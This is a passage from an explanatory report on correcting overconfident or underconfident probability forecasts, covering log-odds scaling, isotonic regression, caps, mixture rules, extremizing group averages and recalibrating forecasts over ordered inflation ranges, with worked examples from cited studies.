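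Analysts fit the rule by choosing the a and b that would have given past forecasts the best average log score. Guthrie and Franck (2024) point out in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* that this is a form of logistic regression, the usual statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the stated log-odds as the only predictor. For the invented record of 1,100 forecasts at the start of this report, the best fit is a = 0 and b = 0.64, which turns 99% into 95% and 70% into 63%.

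John Platt developed Platt scaling around 2000 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores can be any number. It uses logistic regression to turn those scores into probabilities. If the scores are log-odds, Platt scaling is the same as the linear rule. Applying it to probabilities instead produces an S-shaped curve that pushes forecasts away from the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this version does little for an overconfident classifier and makes a perfectly calibrated one worse. They also describe beta calibration, which uses separate multipliers for ln p and ln(1−p), so it can correct forecasts near 0 and near 1 by different amounts.

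The linear rule has no effect on a forecast of 100%, because 0.7 times infinity is still infinity. If a single event forecast at 100% doesn't happen, the rule can't be fitted at all, because the average log score is infinite for every positive b. Analysts usually avoid this by replacing 100% with a slightly lower number. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), for example, used 99.9%.

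That replacement is itself a correction, and its size affects the slope, b. The b of 0.36 for the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of 100% comes from replacing 100% with 99%. Replacing it with 99.9% instead gives a b of 0.24.

### Letting the data draw the curve

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, not only a straight line. It starts with the observed frequency at each stated probability and works upwards from the lowest. Whenever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups of forecasts and gives both their combined frequency. If that combined frequency is still lower than the one before it, the method merges again, and it continues until no frequency is lower than the one before. No other non-decreasing curve has a better Brier score on the same past forecasts.

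In that tournament, forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, while forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time. Isotonic regression would give both the same value, somewhere between those two figures. That value would be 87% if there were equal numbers of each forecast, and 85.5% if there were three times as many forecasts of 100%.

Unlike the linear rule, this corrects stated certainty. But it throws away the information that the 95% forecasts were more reliable, which may be sensible if the reversal came from a few surprising events. If this forecaster really is less reliable when claiming certainty, giving the 100% forecasts the lower probability would be more accurate.

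Isotonic regression can also turn uncertain forecasts into certain ones. If the 20 most confident forecasts in a record all came true, the fitted curve ends at 100%, although 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Silva Filho and colleagues note that analysts commonly clip the results to keep them slightly away from 0 and 1. Isotonic regression suits large datasets, such as the 10,000 examples their survey uses in its demonstrations, better than the few dozen forecasts most people have on record.

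### Capping the scale

A cap replaces every forecast above a limit, such as 99%, with that limit. It usually has a matching floor, in this case 1%. Caps need no fitting, and they work on forecasts of 0% or 100%.

A cap worsens the score slightly when the forecaster was right to be confident and can improve it a lot when they weren't. On the log score, stating 99% instead of 99.9% adds 0.009 to the penalty for each success and takes 2.3 off the penalty for each failure. The cap gives a better average score if more than about 0.4% of the forecasts fail, which is four times the failure rate that 99.9% implies. People who claim near-certainty in quizzes and forecasting tournaments fail far more often than that.

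However, a cap treats all forecasts above the limit alike. A 99% cap would give a 1% chance that the UK won't have a parliament next month. An insurer who priced many such risks at 1% would charge far too much. A cap also doesn't correct overconfident forecasts below the limit.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Another approach is to estimate the chance that the reasoning behind a forecast is wrong. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that nobody should give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

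The rule follows from how evidence changes beliefs. To update the odds of a claim, you multiply them by how many times better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite. If you start with odds of one in a million and find evidence that fits the claim a billion times better, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour. Starting odds of zero stay at zero whatever you find. But the rule doesn't set how far from certainty a forecast should stay, so a forecast of 99.9999% satisfies it.

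Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to calculate the distance. When a scientific report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, that figure is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

new p = (1 − m)p + mf

Here m is the chance that the reasoning is flawed, and f, the fallback probability, is the chance of the event if it is flawed. If m = 5% and f = 60%, a forecast of 99.9% becomes 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 60%, or 97.9%. With the same m and f, a forecast of 100% becomes 98%, so the mixture rule also works on stated certainty.

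The same formula can greatly raise a tiny probability. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the original figure would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Under the same two assumptions, the overall chance would still be one in a million.

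Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could lower a moderate forecast as easily as raise it. But it should raise a forecast of one in a billion, because almost any fallback probability is higher than that. It should likewise lower a forecast of 99.9%, since almost any fallback is below it.

### Choosing the chance of a flaw

The weak point of the mixture rule is that someone has to choose m and f. The table shows what happens to a forecast of 99.9%:

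| Chance of a flaw (m) | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 60% | Fallback of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.85% |
| 5% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 91.9% | 98.9% |

The chance of failure ranges from about 0.15% to 18% depending on the assumptions, so they matter far more than whether the original forecast was 99.9% or 99.99%.

Ord and colleagues look for evidence about m in the error rates of careful work. One analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1% to 2% of hospital drug doses involve an error. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results. These figures measure different things. Retractions miss many serious flaws, while many of the statistical mistakes were rounding or copying errors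 that might not change a paper's conclusion. The figures support taking m seriously, but they span a roughly hundredfold range.

It can help to estimate m, the chance that an argument is flawed, in parts. Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. If the chances of these are 99%, 95% and 99%, the argument has a 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 93%, chance of being sound, so m is about 7%. A second argument can reduce m, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If both rely on the same dataset, that chance could be close to 5%.

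The fallback is harder to estimate. If Ord and colleagues had used 50% instead of one in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe in their example would have been one in 2,000 rather than one in a million. Most imaginable catastrophes don't happen, even when the argument that they won't is bad, so the frequency of similar events is a better starting point than 50%.

A forecaster's track record makes it easier to choose m and f. Events forecast at 100% should fail to happen m(1 − f) of the time, so a failure rate of 16% could mean m = 16% and f = 0, or m = 40% and f = 60%. Both pairs lower a forecast of 100% to 84%, but the first lowers a forecast of 70% to 59% and the second lowers it to 66%. The outcomes of the forecaster's moderate forecasts can therefore show which pair is closer.

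A forecaster can also correct for the same doubt twice. Someone who says 97% because they might have misread the question has already applied the mixture rule informally, so m should include only the mistakes they haven't allowed for.

The rules so far have very different effects at different points on the scale:

| Stated probability | Linear rule (b = 0.7) | Cap at 98% | Mixture rule (m = 5%, f = 60%) |
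|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 70% | 69.5% |
| 95% | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 98% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The linear rule suits a forecaster whose judgments are noisy or exaggerated at every level, while the mixture rule suits someone who is usually well calibrated but occasionally makes a serious mistake. The mixture rule changes moderate forecasts very little and near-certain ones a lot, which fits the finding that people exaggerate most when they are most confident. You can also use both, first multiplying the log-odds and then allowing for the chance of a serious mistake.

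### How bold can calibrated forecasts be?

A rule fitted to past outcomes can also make forecasts more extreme. Guthrie and Franck studied predictions by the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight for all 868 regular-season games in North America's National Hockey League in 2020–21. Home teams won 53% of the games, and the forecasts ranged from 26% to 78%. The best-fitting multiplier was 1.40, which means the forecasts were too cautious.

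Guthrie and Franck's method, boldness-recalibration, calculates the probability that a set of forecasts is calibrated. It compares two explanations of the results, each given a starting probability of 50%: either events happen as often as forecast, or the forecasts need some other a and b. The user sets a minimum probability of calibration, such as 95%, and the method finds the a and b that spread the forecasts as widely as possible while meeting that minimum.

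The researchers also tested it on a fake forecaster who chose every probability at random:

| Version | FiveThirtyEight: multiplier | FiveThirtyEight: range | Random forecaster: multiplier | Random forecaster: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 26% to 78% | 1 | 26% to 77% |
| Best fit | 1.40 | 18% to 84% | 0.07 | 51% to 56% |
| Boldest with 95% probability of calibration | 1.96 | 10% to 91% | 0.38 | 43% to 64% |

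The method widened the forecasts that contained real information and narrowed the ones that didn't. But the 95% requirement is weaker than it sounds. With 868 games, a version of the forecasts can meet it even if the best fit makes the results about 46 times as likely. A standard likelihood-ratio test would reject that version as miscalibrated (p ≈ 0.02).

The bolder hockey forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than the originals, 0.233 compared with 0.236. Their log score must have been slightly worse, because the calculated probability of calibration fell from 99% to 95%, and for rules of this type that probability falls only when the log score gets worse. Guthrie and Franck scored the forecasts on the same games they had used to fit the rule, so the result doesn't show which version would do best next season. The best fit is the natural choice if you want the most accurate probability,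 while the boldest version is more useful for seeing how far the forecasts could be stretched before they were clearly inconsistent with the record.

### Why averages often need to be more extreme

Averages of many forecasts are often too cautious, even when the individual forecasters are not. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of different forecasts is never the best way to combine them, even if each forecaster makes the best use of their own information. They recommend moving the average away from the value someone with no special information would give.

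*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged probability forecasts tend to be too cautious. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 99%, but one forecaster's log-odds are too high by 2 and another's are too low by 2. They state 99.9% and 93%, which average about 96%. The errors cancel in log-odds but not in probabilities, because there is much more room below 99% than above it. Taking the median, or averaging the log-odds, largely avoids this problem.

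The other reason, which affects every kind of average, is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and ten people each find a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all ten multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Someone who had all ten pieces should say 98%, but the average of the ten forecasts is still 60%. If all ten people had read the same newspaper article, 60% would be right.

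Satopää and colleagues show that you can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. For example, a basket contains one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two people each see it land on heads once. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The best combined forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but it is 4/5 if they saw different tosses.

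They then built a model in which each forecaster sees part of the relevant information, and what any two forecasters see can overlap. Suppose ten people each see 5% of the information and their average forecast is 60%. The best combined forecast is 61% if any two of them have nine-tenths of their information in common, 68% if they have half in common, and above 99.9% if they have none in common. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends heavily on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is usually unknown.

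Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the average can be too extreme when the experts share information that the person combining their forecasts doesn't have. For example, a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the chance that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Anna and Ben both see one toss land on heads. Anna then privately sees another head, so she says 75%, and Ben privately sees a tail, so he says 50%. Their average is 62.5%, which is too high because it counts the shared head twice. Together they have seen two heads in three tosses, which supports 60%.

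### A multiplier for when little is known

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an amount of extremizing that is reasonably safe when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. Their rule multiplies the average forecast's distance from the prior, the value an uninformed person would give, by a factor that depends on the number of experts. The best factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the group grows.

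In the paper's opening example, US economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.33%, which is 1.67 points below the historical rate. Multiplying this gap by 1.41, the multiplier for three models, puts the combined forecast 2.36 points below 3%, or at about 0.6%.

Neyman and Roughgarden measured a method's success by how much it reduces the squared error of the prior, as a share of the reduction possible with all the experts' information. With five experts, their rule guarantees at least 41% of that reduction, compared with 34% for a plain average and 20% for picking one expert at random. These are worst-case guarantees, so the typical result could be much better.

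The guarantee requires extra information to have diminishing returns, which roughly means that each new expert adds less when you have already heard from others. This condition fails if, for example, two people each see the result of a different fair coin flip and the question is whether the coins match. Each person can only say 50%, but together they know the answer. Extremizing can't recover it, because the average forecast is exactly 50%. Even when the condition holds, the best multiplier depends on how much information the experts share. It is 1 if they all have the same information, and can be as high as 5 if five experts have completely separate information.

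### What extremizing has achieved

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. He applied it to log-odds, although the original result is about estimating quantities such as economic growth. All the averages in this table give more weight to recent forecasts:

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
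|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average of log-odds, moved away from 50% by the multiplier that worked best in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Average of log-odds, moved away from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Average of log-odds, moved away from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's multiplier | 0.106 | 0.340 |

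The theoretical multiplier did almost as well as the one chosen in hindsight, which is encouraging because Sevilla hadn't fitted it to these questions. The best result came from moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". Sevilla acknowledges that forecasters couldn't have known this share exactly in advance, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the Brier score of the average log-odds from 0.130 to 0.116, almost three times the gain from extremizing the average (moving it away from 50%). Neyman told Sevilla that forecasters should ultimately choose the multiplier from data, using the theory only as a guide.

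Satopää and colleagues tested their own model on 44 superforecasters who predicted 123 events. The model estimated the overlap in their information from the forecasts alone. It had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the average probability and 0.128 for the average log-odds. With so few events, a handful of them could account for much of the difference.

They also report that averages from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. The members were well informed and shared what they knew, so each forecast already contained most of the team's information. Groups whose members rated their own expertise higher also needed less extremizing.

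Extremizing is less useful for a single forecast, which has no separate pieces of information to combine. That may be why the √3 multiplier made a language model's single attempts on ForecastBench slightly worse.

### Which way should a forecast move?

The best guide to correcting an extreme probability is the calibration slope for past forecasts of the same kind. A slope below 1 means the next forecast should be less extreme, and a slope above 1 means it should be more extreme. The kind has to be defined fairly narrowly, since on Kalshi the slope was well above 1 for political prices but below 1 for weather prices in the last hour.

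Measuring the slope takes a fair amount of data. With 100 independent forecasts of 90% and *a* fixed at 0, the standard error of the slope is about 0.15. That is just enough to distinguish a true slope of 0.7 from 1, but distinguishing 0.9 from 1 would take about 900 forecasts. With less data than that, a small correction is safer than the full one estimated from the record. Testing the rule on questions not used to fit it is also worthwhile.

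Without a track record, the source of the forecast is the next best guide to how to correct it. One person's near-certain forecast usually needs shrinking, especially if they made it soon after the question opened. An average from people who worked separately and used different sources usually needs extremizing. If they discussed the question or could see each other's forecasts, the average may need no change. If they all relied on the same poll or made the same assumption, it may need shrinking.

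How closely the forecasts agree could also help decide how much to extremize. In a comment on Sevilla's post, a co-author of the √3 result suspected that close agreement is a reason to extremize less, because it suggests that people have the same information. Agreement is only a clue, since people with separate evidence can also reach the same answer.

Sometimes the individual forecasts need shrinking and their average needs extremizing. Suppose three people say 70%, 80% and 100%. The average of their log-odds is infinite, so one person's claim of certainty makes the group's forecast 100%. If you replace 100% with 99.9%, the average is 95%, but if you replace it with 99%, the average is 91%. It is therefore important to correct claims of certainty before averaging the forecasts and deciding whether to make the average more extreme.

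## How can probability be moved between ordered categories?

When a forecaster is too sure of one range of inflation, a correction has to move some of that range's probability to others, and the order of the ranges matters. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) gives an example that suits every method in this section. In early 2001, an economist in the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters assigned probabilities to nine ranges for that year's euro-area inflation. The economist put 50% on the range from 1.5% to 2.0%, split the rest among three other ranges, and gave the remaining five no chance. Inflation turned out to be 2.35%.

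### Neighbours, or every category

Neighbour smoothing passes a fixed share of each category's probability to the category on either side. If the share is s, then:

new pᵢ = (1 − 2s)pᵢ + s·pᵢ₋₁ + s·pᵢ₊₁

Uniform mixing replaces a share m of the whole forecast with one that treats all C categories as equally likely:

new pᵢ = (1 − m)pᵢ + m/C

With both shares set at 10%, the economist's forecast changes as follows:

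| Range | Inflation | Original | Neighbour smoothing | Uniform mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0% to 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1.0% | 0 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 1.0% to 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 1.5% to 2.0% | 0.50 | 0.445 | 0.461 |
| 6 | 2.0% to 2.5% | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| 7 | 2.5% to 3.0% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 3.0% to 3.5% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
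| 9 | Above 3.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

Neighbour smoothing gives the right answer if the economist understands the economy but has a 10% chance of being one range too low and a 10% chance of being one range too high. It insures against near misses. Uniform mixing insures against a completely wrong picture, such as a misread question or an oil shock that nobody considered. The log score, where lower is better, shows what each kind of insurance costs and what it pays:

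| Inflation turns out to be | Original | Neighbour smoothing | Uniform mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 2.0% (the favourite) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 2.0% to 2.5% (what happened) | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.5% to 1.0% | Infinite | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| 3.0% to 3.5% | Infinite | 5.30 | 4.50 |
| Above 3.5% | Infinite | Infinite | 4.50 |

Neighbour smoothing adds little probability to the range from 3.0% to 3.5%, because the economist had put only 5% on the range next to it. A second round of smoothing is needed to add any to the top range, and that would give it only a 1 in 2,000 chance. Uniform mixing is a much simpler way to add probability to ranges far from the forecast.

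### End categories and unequal ranges

An end category has only one neighbour, so the smoothing formula needs a special case there. The simplest solution is for the end category to keep the share that would have gone to the missing neighbour, leaving it with 90% of its original probability instead of 80%. A forecast that gives all nine categories the same probability then stays unchanged. If each end category gave both shares to its one neighbour, smoothing would needlessly lower the probability of each end category from 11.1% to 10% and raise that of the category beside it to 12.2%.

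The top range also has no upper limit. Inflation of 3.6% and inflation of 10% both count as "above 3.5%", so a forecast that misses by one range could be wrong by several percentage points. A forecaster who cares about the difference has to split the range before smoothing.

Both rules depend on where the survey's designers drew the boundaries. If they had used quarter-point ranges, passing 10% to each neighbour would move that probability only half as far. The choice of boundaries is a larger problem for uniform mixing. The survey had one range for inflation below zero in 2001, but by mid-2009 it had 14 ranges, five of them below zero. A 10% uniform share would have given falling prices a 1.1% chance in 2001 and a 3.6% chance in 2009, purely because the ranges had changed.

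A forecaster can avoid this by mixing in the historical frequency of each range instead of a uniform forecast. Both versions apply the earlier mixture rule for flawed arguments, but with a fallback probability for each range instead of just one.

### When the neighbours are the wrong alternatives

Suppose that inflation next year depends mainly on whether the government abolishes a fuel tax. Inflation will be about 1.2% if the tax is abolished and about 3.2% if it stays. A forecaster who thinks abolition is 90% likely puts 90% on the fourth range, which contains 1.2%, and 10% on the eighth, which contains 3.2%. If this forecaster tends to be overconfident about politics, the eighth range should get more than 10%. Neighbour smoothing instead cuts it to 8% and puts 9% on each of the third and fifth ranges, where inflation is unlikely to be whether or not the tax is abolished.

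When a forecast has two peaks like this, a better approach is to correct the probability of the event that separates them. Lowering the chance of abolition from 90% to 80% gives the eighth range a probability of 20%. The forecaster can then move a little probability from each peak to the ranges beside it, to allow for errors in the two inflation figures.

Research on image recognition supports moving probability to the most likely alternatives, although its categories have no natural order. Engineers usually train a neural network to put 100% on the correct label for each photograph. One way to reduce the resulting overconfidence is to train it towards 90% instead, with the other 10% spread evenly over all the labels. Liu and JaJa (2020) gave more of that 10% to labels similar to the correct one in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, so the target for a photograph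 of a dolphin put more probability on "seal" than on "rose".

They tried this with three networks on each of two collections of images. When they judged similarity by the meaning of the labels, the calibration error over all labels was 35% to 81% lower than with even spreading. When they compared the images pixel by pixel, one of the six networks did worse than with even spreading, so a poor measure of similarity can be worse than none. These networks learned from the altered labels during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same idea would correct a finished forecast.

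### How much to mix in

The 10% shares above were arbitrary. Hogg (2008), in *Data analysis recipes*, provides a way to choose the amount of uniform mixing when a forecast comes from counting past cases. He points out that a category may be empty only by chance, so he adds a constant α to the count in every category:

pᵢ = (Nᵢ + α) / (N + Cα)

Here Nᵢ is the number of cases in category i and N is the total. The result is the same as uniform mixing with a share of Cα/(N + Cα).

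Suppose the economist's probabilities had come from 20 comparable years, with 3, 10, 6 and 1 of them in the four middle ranges. Adding 1 to every range's count would be the same as mixing in 31% of a uniform forecast. With 200 years in the same proportions, it would be only 4%, which makes sense because empty ranges need less added probability when there is more evidence.

To choose α, Hogg removes each observation in turn, calculates the probability that the others give it, and picks the value with the best total log score. For the 20 invented years, the best α is about 0.2. This gives a uniform forecast 8% of the weight, close to the 10% guessed earlier, and gives each empty range a 0.9% chance. The method assumes that the future will resemble the recorded years, so it can't allow for unprecedented changes.

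Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, used past scores to decide how much weight to give a uniform forecast. They combined the forecasts of 18 economists from the European Central Bank survey with those of an invented nineteenth forecaster who always gives every range the same probability. Each quarter, they chose the weights that would have given the best log score over the previous 20 quarters.

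From 2001 to 2019, the basic version of these combinations had an average log score of 1.88, compared with 1.98 for a simple average of the economists' forecasts and 2.02 for the best single economist. The weights on the real economists also changed, so the uniform forecaster may explain little of the improvement.

The corrections also changed direction over time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the weighting moved probability upwards, mainly from the range between 1.0% and 1.5% to the ranges between 1.5% and 2.5%, because the simple average had been predicting too little inflation. From 2008, it moved probability out of the middle, to below 0.5% and above 3.0%. A forecaster who had learned from the first period to shift forecasts upwards would have been poorly prepared for the second, when forecasts needed to be more spread out.

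Some of the economists had given no probability to the range that contained the outcome, which would have made their log scores infinite. Diebold and colleagues made the scores usable by giving that range 1% after the fact. A forecaster can't do this, because they don't know in advance which empty range will contain the outcome. Giving 1% to every empty range in the 2001 example would take a total of 5% from the other four.

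### One parameter for the whole forecast

Han and Budescu wanted a rule that could either spread or sharpen a set of ordered probabilities with a single parameter. They start from the cumulative probabilities, the running totals that give the chance of inflation below each boundary. For the 2001 forecast these are 0, 0, 0, 0.15, 0.65, 0.95, 1, 1 and 1. They then apply a version of the linear rule in log-odds to each total:

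new log-odds = b × old log-odds + (1 − b) × log-odds of 1/C

A parameter b below 1 moves every total towards 1/C, which is 1/9 here, and a value above 1 moves every total away from 1/C. With two categories, 1/C is 50% and the formula reduces to the one-parameter rule for yes-or-no questions.

The parameter that gives the best score for this forecast is 0.62. The probability of inflation below 2.0% starts at 65%, which is also 0.62 in log-odds. The new log-odds are 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × (−2.08), or −0.41, which is a probability of 40%. The cumulative probabilities for the fourth to seventh ranges become 0.13, 0.40, 0.74 and 1. Subtracting each from the next gives the new probabilities of the ranges.

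The three empty ranges at the bottom and the two at the top stay empty, because no value of b changes a total of 0 or 1. Han and Budescu acknowledge that many end ranges in the survey had a probability of zero, and suggest that a better method might account for how forecasters use the categories. For now, anyone applying the rule needs to fill the gaps first, with uniform mixing or something similar.

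A less obvious problem is that the rule shifts the forecast as well as spreading it. Almost all of the totals that matter are above 1/9, so a parameter below 1 lowers them. Lowering the chance that inflation is below each boundary shifts the forecast towards higher inflation. The seventh range rises from 5% to 26%, while the fourth falls slightly.

The direction depends on which end the numbering starts from. If range 1 were "above 3.5%" and range 9 were "below 0%", the same parameter would push the forecast towards lower inflation. A fixed point of 0.5 instead of 1/9 avoids this:

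| Range | Original | Fixed point 1/9 | Fixed point 1/9, ranges numbered in reverse | Fixed point 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1.0% to 1.5%) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 5 (1.5% to 2.0%) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 6 (2.0% to 2.5%) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 7 (2.5% to 3.0%) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Score (lower is better) | 0.112 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.109 |

The score in the last row is Han and Budescu's ordinal Brier score, which is twice the ranked probability score. Their rule almost halves the score, but makes it much worse when the ranges are in reverse order. The version with a fixed point of 0.5 spreads the forecast around its median and gives the same answer in either order. It barely improves the score, which falls only to 0.108 even with the best possible parameter. Nearly all of the improvement in this example therefore came from shifting the forecast towards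 higher inflation, which happened to be right.

1/C makes sense for the probability of a single range, because someone who knew nothing would give each of nine ranges 1/9. It doesn't suit running totals, because the same person would give a 1/9 chance of inflation below the first boundary but an 8/9 chance below the last. If you apply the rule with a parameter of 0.62 to the running totals of a uniform forecast, the probability of the top range rises from 11% to 38%.

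Another solution is to apply the rule to each range's probability and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The four middle ranges become 18%, 43%, 29% and 9%. This method doesn't depend on how the ranges are numbered, but it also ignores their order. A range gains or loses probability because of how much it already had, regardless of which ranges are next to it.

### Results on the European survey

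Han and Budescu tested their rule on about 30,000 forecasts that 99 experts made between 2001 and 2017 for inflation, economic growth and unemployment. They first chose the best parameter for each forecast after the outcome was known. The average score improved from 0.217 to 0.105 for inflation, from 0.299 to 0.192 for growth, and from 0.219 to 0.122 for unemployment.

These gains show only what the rule could achieve with perfect hindsight. A second economist in the 2001 survey put 70% on the correct range and 30% on the one above. The best parameter for that forecast was 3.91, which raised the 70% to more than 99%. Nobody could have known beforehand to sharpen this forecast but spread the first economist's.

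The best parameter was below 1 for most forecasts, which Han and Budescu take as a sign that most needed to be less extreme. This is hard to judge because the rule also moves probability sideways. For unemployment five or six years ahead, the median parameter was 0. At that value the rule produces a confident forecast, with at least 92% on the highest range that the forecaster had considered possible. This probably scored well because unemployment rose far above expectations after 2008.

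Han and Budescu also found that the median of the corrected forecast was closer to the outcome than the original median in 76% of inflation forecasts, which they present as an added benefit. Spreading a forecast evenly around its median would not have moved the median, so this is more evidence that the rule was correcting the location of the forecasts.

The fairer test used parameters from earlier periods. In the version that worked best, Han and Budescu averaged the experts' forecasts, found the best parameter for the average, and used it in the next period. The table shows the average score before and after the correction:

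| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction improved all three sets of current-year forecasts by about a third. Of the longer forecasts, it improved only those for next year's inflation, and only slightly. The parameter for correcting long forecasts has to be estimated from old ones. The error in a five-year forecast from 2003 is not known until 2008, when it can help correct a forecast for 2013. By then the economy may have changed, as it did in this period.

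The current-year results warrant caution. Four consecutive surveys cover the same year's inflation, so a parameter from the previous quarter's survey would already incorporate the outcome being forecast. In their worked example, Han and Budescu wait for the outcome before reusing a parameter, but the example covers forecasts for the following year and doesn't show what they did for current-year forecasts.

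The other reason is an oddity in their comparison of methods. Parameters from averaged forecasts gave an inflation score of 0.092, which is better than the 0.105 that should have been the best score the rule could achieve. Either the search for the best parameters missed better ones, or the two figures describe different sets of forecasts. If 0.092 is the score of the averaged forecasts, some of the gain comes from averaging.

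A second version avoids the second doubt by using the median of the earlier individual parameters. It improved the current-year inflation score by less, from 0.090 to 0.078, and made 72% of current-year forecasts across the three subjects more accurate.

### Learning from where past outcomes fell

A longer record makes it possible to correct a forecast without choosing a fixed point. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, start by finding where each past outcome fell within its forecast. The 2001 economist gave a 65% chance of inflation below 2.0% and a 95% chance of inflation below 2.5%. If the 30% between those two figures is spread evenly, the actual inflation of 2.35% was at the 86th percentile of the forecast.

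The percentiles at which outcomes fall in a forecaster's distributions show what kind of error the forecaster makes, though a single percentile shows little. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes will fall in each tenth of the percentile scale. Too many outcomes near both ends mean the forecasts are too narrow, and too many near the middle mean they are too wide. If the outcomes gather at one end, the forecasts are too high or too low.

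The correction then takes four steps:

1. Find the percentile of every past outcome within its forecast.
2. For each percentile u, calculate G(u), the share of past outcomes that fell at or below it.
3. Replace each cumulative probability F in the new forecast with G(F).
4. Subtract each new total from the next to get the probability of each category.

Suppose the economist has made 100 earlier forecasts. Twenty outcomes fell in the lowest tenth of the scale, 20 in the highest tenth, and the other 60 evenly in between, so the forecasts were too narrow. The 2001 forecast gave a 15% chance of inflation below 1.5%. In the record, 20% of outcomes fell below the 10th percentile and another 3.75% between the 10th and the 15th, so the corrected chance is 23.75%. The other totals follow in the same way:

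| Range | Original | Original running total | Corrected running total | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.2875 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The most likely range loses a quarter of its probability, and the two outer ranges gain. The forecast would also have shifted towards the higher ranges, but only if past outcomes had tended to be higher than expected. Numbering the ranges in reverse doesn't change the result, because it also reverses the percentiles.

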